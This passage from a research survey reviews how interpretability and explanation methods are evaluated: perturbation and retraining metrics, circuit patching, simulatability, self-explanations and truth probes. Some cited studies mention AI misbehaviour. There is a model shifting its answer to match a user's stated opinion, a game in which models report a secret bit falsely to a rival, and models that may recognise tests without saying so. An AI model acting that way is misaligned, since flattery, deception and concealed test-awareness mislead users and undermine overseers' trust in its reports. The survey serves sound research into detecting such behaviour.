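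Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, found that deleting or blurring random pixels sometimes changed the predictions of standard image classifiers, even though most of the picture was still visible. In some of their comparisons, the usual tests gave similar results for real attribution maps and random ones.

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a solution in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes the top-ranked pixels from every image in a dataset, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Images with missing pixels therefore resemble the new model's training data. If accuracy drops much more than it does when random pixels are removed, the ranking probably picked out important pixels.

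Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues retrained five times for every combination of attribution method and amount removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used eight methods, five amounts and three repeats, or 120 training runs. That was too many for the large ImageNet dataset, so the researchers used the much smaller CIFAR-10. Retraining a modern language model even once would usually be infeasible.

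Retraining makes the reference more independent of the attribution method, but only by making it less relevant to the target model. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of new models, so it indicates which features are useful in the dataset more than which features the original model uses. Suppose the target model relies on "superb" and ignores "great", and most positive reviews contain both. If we remove "superb" everywhere, a new model can learn to use "great" instead, so accuracy hardly drops and a correct attribution looks wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that with fully redundant features, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new model can also use clues that the original never had, such as the positions of the missing pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*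 (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry attribution maps.

Cohen and colleagues keep the original model and try to make the altered images more natural. They take the class that the classifier considers second most likely, ask an image generator to repaint the top-ranked regions to match it, and check whether the classifier switches to that class. A switch to any other class does not count. For one common family of image classifiers, the attribution method SmoothGrad ranked first on the older tests, but GradCAM or FullGrad did better on the new one.

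The test is still slightly circular. When the classifier does switch, the method under test produces an attribution map for the new image, and the score depends on whether that map highlights the repainted regions or those already associated with the second class. Cohen and colleagues also report that their rankings agree better with people's preferences, which is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

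In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), Zhao and Aletras remove words in a text only partially. They set random entries of each word's vector to zero, and how many depends on the word's attribution score. They assess the resulting metrics by their *diagnosticity*, the probability that a metric ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. This measure comes from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022). Since nobody knows which explanation is more faithful, researchers pair a real attribution with random scores and assume that the real one is more faithful.

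Partial removal raised diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Even the improved results are poor, since a coin toss would get 0.5, although the calculation lowers them by giving no credit for ties. Either the metrics are weak, or the attributions are often no better than random scores.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found another fault in these metrics. The scores determine how much of the text the metric keeps, so a method that gives every word a high score keeps more of it. On long film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 words on average, while several gradient methods kept about 20. Random scores came second out of eight methods on sufficiency. Huang and Chan fix this by raising all of a method's scores to a power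 chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. They repeat the comparison for shares from 5% to 95%.

Under the repaired comprehensiveness metric, Huang and Chan's own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average on both models they tested, by 0.919 to 0.887 on one and 0.520 to 0.517 on the other. They say that its design suits this kind of metric and may suit tests based on strict rankings less well. No method was consistently best on sufficiency. On the short film-review sentences of SST-2, random scores still ranked second out of nine for comprehensiveness on one model and first on the other. The repair removes an unfair advantage, but the altered vectors may still be unlike anything the model processes in ordinary text, as Huang and Chan acknowledge.

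### Circuits found and scored by patching

The same structure appears when researchers attribute behaviour to parts of the model. A *circuit* is a set of components and connections thought to perform a particular task. To find one, researchers replace activations and see which replacements disrupt the output. This is called *ablation*, or *patching* when the new activations come from another input. To score the circuit, they replace the activations outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) observe in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that researchers therefore use the same operation to find explanations and to evaluate them.

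Their main example is a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The correct next word is "Mary". Let $m$ be the full model's scores for the two names before normalisation, and $c$ the scores once everything outside the circuit has been replaced. Faithfulness is the percentage of the full model's margin that survives:

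$$100 \times \frac{c_{\text{correct}} - c_{\text{incorrect}}}{m_{\text{correct}} - m_{\text{incorrect}}}.$$

The original score was 87%. Miller and colleagues varied seemingly minor details: whether to replace whole components or single connections, whether to substitute an average activation or one from another sentence, and whether to make the replacement at every word position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Even with a fixed procedure, scores varied widely between sentences, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

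They also studied a tiny model that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its workings were known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input therefore has no effect, but replacing it with zeros destroys information the model needs. Three automatic discovery methods, all based on replacing activations with those from another input, seemed to make mistakes when compared with the circuit required under zeros. They perfectly recovered the circuit required under their own kind of replacement. Knowing the program did not settle which circuit was correct, because that depended on whether working out the positions counted as part of the task.

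In this case, circuits can disagree with a reference because the two use different replacements. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that replacements can also mislead researchers who are choosing between circuits. They compared circuits of equal size on faithfulness, meaning how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's, and on behavioural performance, meaning how often its answers matched the full model's on new prompts. Among circuits from four discovery methods, the one with the better faithfulness score had the worse behavioural performance in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. In a separate experiment with edited versions of a circuit for comparing years, the share of such pairs rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when the faithfulness test used zeros instead of activations from other prompts.

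Geng and colleagues attribute this to the components inside the circuit running on inputs that the full model would never have given them. When the researchers restored some of the full model's signals, 96 of 100 wrong choices reversed, though they had selected these 100 from the persistent cases. Their behavioural measure is also limited because it too comes from running a patched circuit. For the 13.2% to 24.4% figures, both measures used the same type of replacement, so some of the disagreement may reflect the difference between matching probabilities and matching answers.

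Real circuits also contain something like the two interchangeable words. In GPT-2's circuit for names, a main group of components copies the right name to the output, and a backup group takes over if researchers disable the main one. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) report in *Slaying the Hydra* that the usual patching score is 0.14 for the main group and 0.74 for the backups. The main group looks unimportant because the backups compensate for its loss. When the researchers also held selected later components at their normal values to prevent them from compensating, the main group scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

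They then built a discovery method that searches for sets of components with large patching effects of this kind. It beat competing methods on "kill", their measure of the performance lost when the circuit's activations are replaced. This result is partly built in, because kill is a rescaled version of nearly the same quantity that the method maximises. It is not entirely built in, because they used new prompts and let the other components respond freely. The method also still came out ahead when they subtracted the damage to other tasks, which the search had not tried to minimise.

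Circuits sometimes fail patching tests. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), 17 of 59 circuits found with EAP scored below 0.3 on the same kind of data they came from, on a scale where 0 is a fully ablated model and 1 is the intact one. Four scored zero or less. EAP estimates the effects of patching from gradients, so actual patching was a fair check of its estimates. The scale is less reliable. Of the study's 817 scores, 125 fell outside the range from 0 to 1 because the score divides by a difference that can be very small. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports similar instability on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

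*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperforms all 100. This shows that the discovery method does better than chance, which is a modest achievement for a method that selects connections by their effects. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, replaces the single faithfulness score with six types of check, including different replacements, paraphrased prompts and a comparison of circuits found from different samples of the same task.

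### A fair test of a narrow claim

Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use perturbation tests to compare attribution methods. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the most faithful method in general. But if deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.50, that remains a fact about the model whatever anyone later discovers about its internals. A test based on this deletion is fair as long as the claim being tested is about the deletion's effect.

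Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) develop this defence in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They show that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each rank two explanations in the opposite order to the others. In their view, this happens because an explanation such as a list of important words is ambiguous. It could mean that the answer depends on those words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those words are enough for the answer, which sufficiency tests. In the toy model, "great" correctly does well on one test and badly on the other. It is enough by itself for an output of 1, so its sufficiency is 0, the ideal value. But the output doesn't depend on "great" while "superb" is present, so its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst value.

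Miller and colleagues take a similar view of circuits. They think researchers should replace activations with zeros if they want the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all, and with averages if they take for granted that the next word is a name and want to know how the model picks the right one.

If the claim is only that deleting a word has a certain effect, leave-one-out already measures that effect. Deleting the word is a useful test of a gradient or regression that estimates the effect. Testing a broader claim, such as that the model relies on the praise in a review however it is phrased, requires perturbations that the attribution method did not use, such as natural rewordings.

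Shanklin and colleagues examine a case in which the choice of claim affects people. When US lenders refuse credit, they must give the applicant the main reasons, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed finding the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. Their method uses Shapley values to divide the difference in the model's score among factors such as credit history, then names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that reasons chosen this way always come first in one perturbation test. The test replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with those of the reference profile, and correlates the change in the model's score with the share of the named factors in the swap.

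Because this result is a mathematical identity, it cannot show that the notice gives the right reasons. Which reasons are right depends on what the notice is for, and one purpose is to help applicants improve their applications. Suppose that high debt and a short credit history are each enough for a refusal, like the two words in the toy model. Both factors can have large Shapley values, and a notice that names both may describe the decision accurately. But an applicant who reads it and pays off the debt will still be refused, because the short credit history is enough on its own.

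## Is an explanation good if it predicts what the model will do?

The applicant pays off the debt and, based on the lender's notice, expects the model to approve the changed application. That prediction is wrong. Many researchers judge explanations by showing them to an observer and counting how often the observer correctly predicts the model's output. This method also works for written reasons, which have no scores to compare with the effects of deletions.

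*Simulatability* is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's outputs:

$$\text{simulatability} = \mathrm{Acc}(\hat{y}\mid x, e) - \mathrm{Acc}(\hat{y}\mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $e$ is the explanation, $\hat{y}$ is the target model's output, and Acc is the share of outputs that the observer predicts correctly. The observer can be a person or another language model. If the target model calls a good film bad, the right prediction is "negative". The second term is the observer's accuracy without the explanation, so simulatability is how much the explanation improves that accuracy.

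### Explanations that contain the answer

An observer who reads "so the review is positive" can copy the answer and ignore the reasons. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They don't consider it a fault in itself, because people's explanations usually reveal the answer too. They estimate that human explanations did so about 85% of the time for a set of commonsense questions and about 97% for SNLI, a set of sentence pairs whose logical relation the model must identify.

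To find out whether the rest of an explanation contributes anything, they first show the observer the explanation without the input. If the observer can still name the model's answer, the explanation counts as leaking. They then calculate simulatability separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and take the plain average of the two results. For example, 100 film reviews might give these figures:

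| Explanations | Number | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Simulatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 81 | 90 | +10 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 8 | 6 | −20 points |
| All | 100 | 89 | 96 | +7 points |

Ordinary simulatability is 7 points, but the adjusted score is (10 − 20)/2 = −5 because the explanations helped only when they gave away the answer.

Hase and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model to answer the commonsense questions and explain its answers. Observers who saw the model's explanations predicted 92.3% of its answers, while observers who saw people's explanations predicted 90.1% of those people's answers. The adjusted scores were −1.3 for the model, indistinguishable from zero, and 14.7 for people. When crowdworkers rated the explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the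 answer.

The adjustment is rough. In the example, ten reviews count as much as the other ninety, and when 97% of explanations leak the answer, half of the score depends on the remaining 3%. Observers can still gain by copying leaked answers, so the adjustment limits the effect of leakage but doesn't remove it.

### Highlighted words that act as a code

An explanation can also give away the answer without stating it. A method could explain each answer by highlighting one word of the review, "the" whenever the model answered "positive" and "is" whenever it answered "negative". An observer who has learned this code will predict every answer, although neither word has anything to do with the film.

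*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) showed that such codes can arise without anyone intending them. Some explanation methods train two networks together, a selector that picks a few parts of the input and a predictor that guesses the label from those parts alone. Training rewards both for correct guesses, so the selector can work out the label itself and pass it on through its choice of parts. One such method, L2X, identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel out of 784. The labels here were the true digits, but a selector could pass on a model's answers in the same way.

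Jethani and colleagues address this by training a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on randomly chosen parts of the input, so it cannot learn the code. Under EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy fell to 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The remove-and-retrain test from the previous section would have missed the problem, because its new model could learn the code during retraining. The accuracy of Jethani and colleagues' own explanation method fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. This comparison somewhat favours their method, which also trains its predictor on random parts of the input.

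Using random parts doesn't prevent every trick. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that looks up the model's predicted label and then selects words statistically associated with it. The method doesn't examine how the model used those words, so it would highlight "superb" after any "positive" answer, even if the model hadn't relied on that word. The selected words do indicate the label, so the method needs no code to convey it. EVAL-X's accuracy rose as the method selected more words, until it matched the 92.5% achieved with the full texts.

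Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define encoding in general terms in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. Roughly, an explanation encodes the label if knowing which parts were chosen helps predict the label even when we already know what those parts contain. In the example above, the fact that the method highlighted "the" reveals the label, even though the word itself is nearly useless for judging a review. They also found encoding in explanations generated by a language model.

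### Predictions about changed inputs

Leakage matters much less if the observer has to predict the answer to a different question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. An observer should then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" Researchers call the changed input a *counterfactual* and this version of the test *counterfactual simulatability*.

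To isolate the explanation's contribution, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the observer make two predictions:

$$\hat{y}^{(1)}_{\text{cf}} = P(x, y, x_{\text{cf}}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)}_{\text{cf}} = P(x, y, e, x_{\text{cf}}),$$

where $P$ is the observer, $y$ is the model's original answer and $x_{\text{cf}}$ is the changed input. The observer knows the original answer both times, so an explanation that merely repeats it adds nothing.

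Chen and colleagues measured *precision*, the share of changed questions on which the model's answer matches what a reader would infer from the explanation. They left out questions for which the explanation implied no answer. For example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that was not hard to get. Precision was about 80% for questions with two possible answers, and it did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations.

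The test can detect bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But they didn't measure how well observers would have done without the explanations, so we can't tell from the 80% figure how much the explanations helped.

The choice of changed inputs also affects the result. Chen and colleagues describe a model that compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea. An observer can't predict whether the model will output that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill without knowing the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't cover. Small changes to the input avoid this problem, but then the model will often repeat its original answer, which an observer can guess without an explanation.

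### Odd behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues' study, which compared predictions with and without interpretability tools, used changed inputs on a large scale. Earlier tests mostly relied on hints planted in exam questions. Karvonen and colleagues instead looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, with a pipeline called CHIVE that has four stages:

1. **Sample.** The target model writes 30 responses to each prompt. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots.
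2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour in a single response, which stays the same from then on.
3. **Investigate.** An Opus agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It typically runs 10 to 15 such experiments, including some meant to rule out rival explanations.
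4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers keep investigations that average at least 8 out of 10.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B-IT to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made an equivalent mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 responses contained the error. With `upper` and `lower`, about 57% did. Removing the surrounding code made no real difference, so the parameter names evidently caused the error.

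Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims for the prediction test. Every claim says that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard claims that fall in between, so that chance variation among 30 responses rarely produces a wrong label. Renaming the parameters changed the frequency by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are also plausible, because the agent had considered them worth testing.

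Karvonen and colleagues kept 1,294 claims about Gemma after removing those with vague causes, effects that didn't reproduce, or edits that changed several things at once. A predictor read the conversation and the claim, and could make up to five calls to one of three tools: an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words; or a sparse autoencoder, which splits them into labelled features.

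None of the tools in the earlier comparison helped Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 scored 0.819 without tools and between 0.809 and 0.812 with them. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, or with the full set of 4,433 Gemma claims before filtering. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

Each tool changed the predictor's verdict on 8% to 16% of claims, usually towards "this edit will have no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, the predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but a language-model judge found only 3 of 479 true claims for which they explicitly stated that one caused the other.

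One of the tool's failures involved a request about the goals of Twitch streamers. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared only in that default and judged the claim correctly.

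The test puts such tools at a disadvantage in one respect, because every true claim concerns an edit to the prompt, so the cause is somewhere in the text that the predictor reads. In earlier studies, the same kinds of tools did help people or agents discover quirks that researchers had trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the activations in those cases often revealed concepts that weren't in the prompt.

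### Why the tools could only read

A predictor that could change the prompt or the activations could more or less run the experiment itself, for instance by renaming the parameters and reporting what Gemma did. Karvonen and colleagues' read-only rule prevents this, but it also excludes activation patching and other methods that work by intervening. Under this rule, the highest achievable score is unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. We can still compare the tools by measuring how much each one improves on predictions made from the conversation alone.

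Karvonen and colleagues also object more broadly to their own test because predicting the result of an edited prompt has no direct use when anyone with access to the target model could just run it. They defend the test as a proxy for questions that nobody can check by running a prompt. For example, Anthropic has used interpretability tools to investigate whether its models recognise that they are being tested without saying so. A tool that reliably explains behaviour in cases with known answers would deserve more trust in cases like this, and failure on the easier cases would be a reason to doubt it.

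As they acknowledge, this argument depends on how much the two kinds of cases have in common. If a model hides its recognition of a test, the conversation may contain little evidence of it, so even a strong reader would provide a weak baseline. A tool that is redundant when the cause is in the prompt could still be useful in such a case, but the null result means we cannot assume it would be.

### When self-explanations help

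Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion about explanations that models write for their own answers. They gave 18 models short profiles and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The changed inputs were other profiles from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. The 7,000 pairs included some moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

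Five language models predicted the answers with and without the explanations. Since a good baseline leaves little room for improvement, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest possible gain:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that explanations produce. If they raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, that is 6 of a possible 20 points, so NSG is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%, which corresponds to raw gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points. Average NSG was lowest for the moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and highest for diabetes, at 42.8%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested human participants as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive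 too.

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations misled the predictors, leaving all five with the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve into the men.

An explanation might help predict a model's answers only because it sets out what any sensible model would consider. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 NSG points higher in all five families. They take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves.

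The differences are consistent, but the substitute explanations still achieved between 88% and 95% of the original gain, so most of the benefit did not depend on the explanation coming from the target model. The rest need not come from knowledge of how the model produced its answer. A model might tend to assess chest pain in a particular way, and that tendency could influence both its explanation for one patient and its answer about the next. Its explanations would then predict its answers better than another model's could, even if it wrote them without access to its earlier computation.

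In a different test for privileged knowledge, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen's behaviour. Qwen was then no better than Llama at predicting how edits would affect Qwen, and the same was true with the roles reversed. This suggests that examples of a model's behaviour can be as useful to another model as to the model itself, although other researchers have found a self-knowledge advantage for the same pair of models in tests with planted hints.

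They also found that ordinary self-explanations gave no uplift on their own claims, whether the observer was a small model or Opus 4.8. They suggest the difference from Mayne and colleagues' result may come from the tasks. An explanation can say which of the handful of features in a profile mattered, but a long conversation contains many possible causes, and the explanation may not address the one a particular claim is about. Observer strength may also matter, since Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their five predictors were not the best available.

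### Better on hints than on general questions

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used prediction as a training signal. They rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict the first model's answers to changed inputs. In one setting, the original prompt contained a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the changed prompt did not. In the other, a language model wrote related questions, for example by replacing "most" with "least".

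The training raised scores by about 35 points for hints but only 2 points for general questions. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and said she thought the answer was no. Before training, the model mentioned her opinion in passing in its reasoning, then argued for "no" on moral grounds. After training, it argued that the act was wrong but said it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". An observer could now predict that the model would answer "yes" without the hint.

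The 35-point and 2-point figures are not directly comparable. For hints, Hase and Potts combined the share of influenced answers that the observer detected with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identified. For general questions, they used plain accuracy. They also selected general questions on which the target model and the observer disagreed about the correct answer, which made prediction harder.

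The improvement on the general questions seems even smaller when broken down by dataset. On two of the four datasets, accuracy rose because the model's answers became easier to predict, even without seeing the reasoning. On the other two, the advantage from seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. With hints, by contrast, an observer without the reasoning did not improve, so the gain came from the new reasoning.

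Improvement on questions with planted hints did not carry over to ordinary questions. Hase and Potts's training data included reasoning rewritten to say that a hint had influenced the answer, so a model could learn when to mention hints without learning to describe its other reasons. Success with planted hints is therefore weak evidence that a model's explanations will be informative on ordinary questions.

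### Correct predictions and internal processes

An explanation can correctly predict a model's answers while leaving out part of how the model produces them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was the schoolbook method, which predicts the model's answer to every sum the model gets right. But the explanation omitted the lookup components that helped produce the answer. Testing other sums could reveal the omission only where the model gets the answer wrong, and only if the schoolbook method and the model's actual method lead to different mistakes.

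A faithful explanation can also fail to help people predict the model's output. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful description of it, but no human could use them to predict an answer. Simulatability depends partly on what the observer can understand, so a low score does not prove that an explanation is false.

A clearly wrong prediction is more informative. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, the model chose it in all 30 responses, and it wrote in its chain of thought that the show had been a big hit. If that were the main reason, the order of the list should hardly have mattered. But when they moved the show to last place, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

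Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability researchers aim to explain, not predict. They want explanations that describe the causal mechanism inside the model and that evidence could refute. Karvonen and colleagues use "explanation" in a weaker sense, to mean a claim about behaviour that experiments on the input can test.

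The renamed parameters support a claim of that kind. They show that the names `max` and `min` cause Gemma's error, but not how. Gemma often traced each step of the function correctly before stating the wrong range. It may have computed the right range internally and then discarded it, or never computed it. Renaming the parameters should help in either case. Researchers would probably have to intervene on Gemma's activations to tell which happened, and the prediction test does not allow that.

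## What does a probe show when its labels come from the model's answers?

A researcher could test whether Gemma computes the right range and then discards it by fitting a probe to read the range from its activations. If the probe recovered the right range when Gemma stated the wrong one, Gemma may well have computed it. Several well-known studies report roughly similar results and conclude that language models contain more knowledge than their outputs show. How strongly such a result supports that conclusion depends on where the probe's labels come from.

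### Three kinds of label

Suppose a model reads a scathing film review and answers "positive". A researcher who has saved the activations can attach any of three labels to them:

- A **fact label** records something known independently of the model. Human readers agree that the review is negative, so the label is "negative".
- An **answer label** records what the model answered, here "positive".
- A **correctness label** records whether that answer was right, here "incorrect".

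If a probe succeeds with fact labels, the activations contain information about the fact in a form that a simple classifier can extract. But the probe may be detecting the model's forthcoming answer instead. If the model agrees with human readers on 930 of 1,000 reviews, a probe that detects only the model's answer will score 93% on the fact labels. The researcher has to look at the 70 disagreements to find out whether the probe has learned to detect the fact or the answer.

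*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies an extreme case. Models played a game in which they had to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe for the true bit was fitted on conversations with allies, where the true bit and the required answer are always the same. On conversations with rivals, its AUROC for the true bit was 0.006 at the last layer of a Gemma model trained by reward, so it ranked the cases almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's result does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a retained copy of the prompt, which stated the bit.

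With answer labels, success can be guaranteed. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, set out the arithmetic for questions that a model must answer with YES or NO. Let $h$ be the activation that enters the final multiplication, and let $u$ be the difference between the weights for YES and the weights for NO. The *margin* is the YES score minus the NO score:

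$$m = u^{\top}h.$$

A model that picks the higher-scoring token answers YES whenever $m$ is above zero. A linear probe with weights $u$ therefore predicts every answer perfectly, even if the model's weights are random. A probe at an earlier layer is not guaranteed to succeed, and if it does, it can show how early the answer becomes predictable. Some researchers use such results to question the model's written reasoning.

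Correctness labels depend on both the model's answer and the fact. A probe could predict them by comparing the model's answer with a better answer stored in the activations, but there are easier ways. A probe that reads activations from after the answer can detect that the answer is garbled or incomplete, and one that reads activations from before the answer can detect that the question is hard. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that is weak on history but knows about Abraham Lincoln. A probe that has learned to recognise history questions will wrongly predict that the model's answer about Lincoln is incorrect.

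### Claims that models know more than they show

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used correctness labels. They sampled 30 answers to each question, checked them, and trained the model to predict from the question alone how likely it was to answer correctly. The predictions were good on questions like those in training and partly carried over to other tasks. They acknowledge in a footnote that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general, so they compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, which difficulty alone would not explain. However, training a model on its own record instead of the other's had only a small effect.

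In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) labeled statements by whether they were factually true. They took true statements from tables, such as one giving the atomic number of hydrogen, and made false ones by substituting a value from another row. They trained a small neural network to predict the labels from the model's activations on five topics, then tested it on a sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2-7b. When they gave OPT-6.7b a few examples and asked it whether each statement was true, its accuracy was about 54%.

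They also tested the OPT probe on 245 sentences that OPT had written and three people had fact-checked. Accuracy at the best layer was 64% and rose to 71% when they raised the score needed to call a sentence true. They kept sentences OPT had written out of the training data because a probe could learn which types of sentence the model usually gets right.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced these results but criticised the false statements, which include "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A probe might detect that such a sentence is odd without detecting whether subtler claims are true. Servedio and colleagues built more plausible datasets and found that probes still had difficulty generalising to statements the model wrote.

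Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, returned to correctness labels, which they made by comparing models' free-form answers with reference answers, mostly by automatic rules. Probes did best at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, probes at these tokens reached an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral-7b-instruct, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on output probabilities. But the probes rarely beat the output probabilities on datasets other than the ones they were fitted on.

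They then sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. This improved accuracy, by 30 to 40 points for some categories of question. These large gains are partly due to how the categories were defined, because some consist of questions that the model usually gets wrong. Still, the probe couldn't have picked out the right answers by question difficulty alone, because difficulty is the same for all 30 answers to a question.

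Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made this comparison within a question their main measure. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, and a language model labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference. If the reference answer never appeared in the sample, they added it. For a scoring method $S$, knowledge of a question is

$$K = \frac{\text{number of correct–incorrect pairs in which } S \text{ ranks the correct answer higher}}{\text{number of correct–incorrect pairs}}.$$

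One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58 bus. It has two correct candidate answers and four incorrect ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by Gemma's probability of generating them ordered three pairs correctly, ranking them by its probability of calling each one true when asked ordered five correctly, and ranking them with a probe ordered all eight correctly. On average across three models, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, with gaps of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A probe that only favored the model's most likely answers could not have done this.

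This is the strongest of the four results, but the comparison was uneven. Gekhman and colleagues fitted the probe to labelled answers from about 2,000 other questions, while the output-based scores involved no training. Some of the 40% may therefore reflect what the probe learned from the labels.

### Ten features of the visible answer

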